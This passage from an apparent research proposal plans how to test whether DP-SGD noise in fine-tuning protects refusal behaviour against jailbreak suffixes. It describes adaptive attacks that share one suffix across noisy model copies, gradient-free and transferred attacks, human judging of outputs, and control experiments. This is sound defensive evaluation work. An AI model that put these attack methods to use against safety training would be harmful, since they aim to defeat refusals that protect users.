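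Adaptive attackers should have the parameters, the training code and the same generous attack budget for every training method, including ordinary fine-tuning. Against the noisy models, they could search for one suffix that works on several copies trained with different noise. They should also check for gradient masking by using transferred suffixes and gradient-free attacks. The results should show how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, which would also show how much effort an attack takes.

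**Judging.** Noise may make answers incoherent, so human reviewers should check a sample from every arm and count harmful answers, refusals and nonsense separately.

Two further checks would make a negative result easier to interpret. The researchers could plant a secret in the fine-tuning data and try to extract it. If DP-SGD protects the secret but not the refusals, weak noise is a less likely explanation for the failure. They could also attack a model trained with CAT. If the tests show an improvement from CAT but none from DP-SGD, a flaw in the tests is unlikely to explain the negative result.

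If DP-SGD lowers attack success only on the fixed prompts, attackers can get around the defense. If its advantage disappears when the models compared are equally useful, the noise has only limited what the model learned. If the advantage holds under adaptive attacks and between equally useful models, across many seeds and more than one base model, it would be the first direct evidence that gradient noise protects against jailbreaks.
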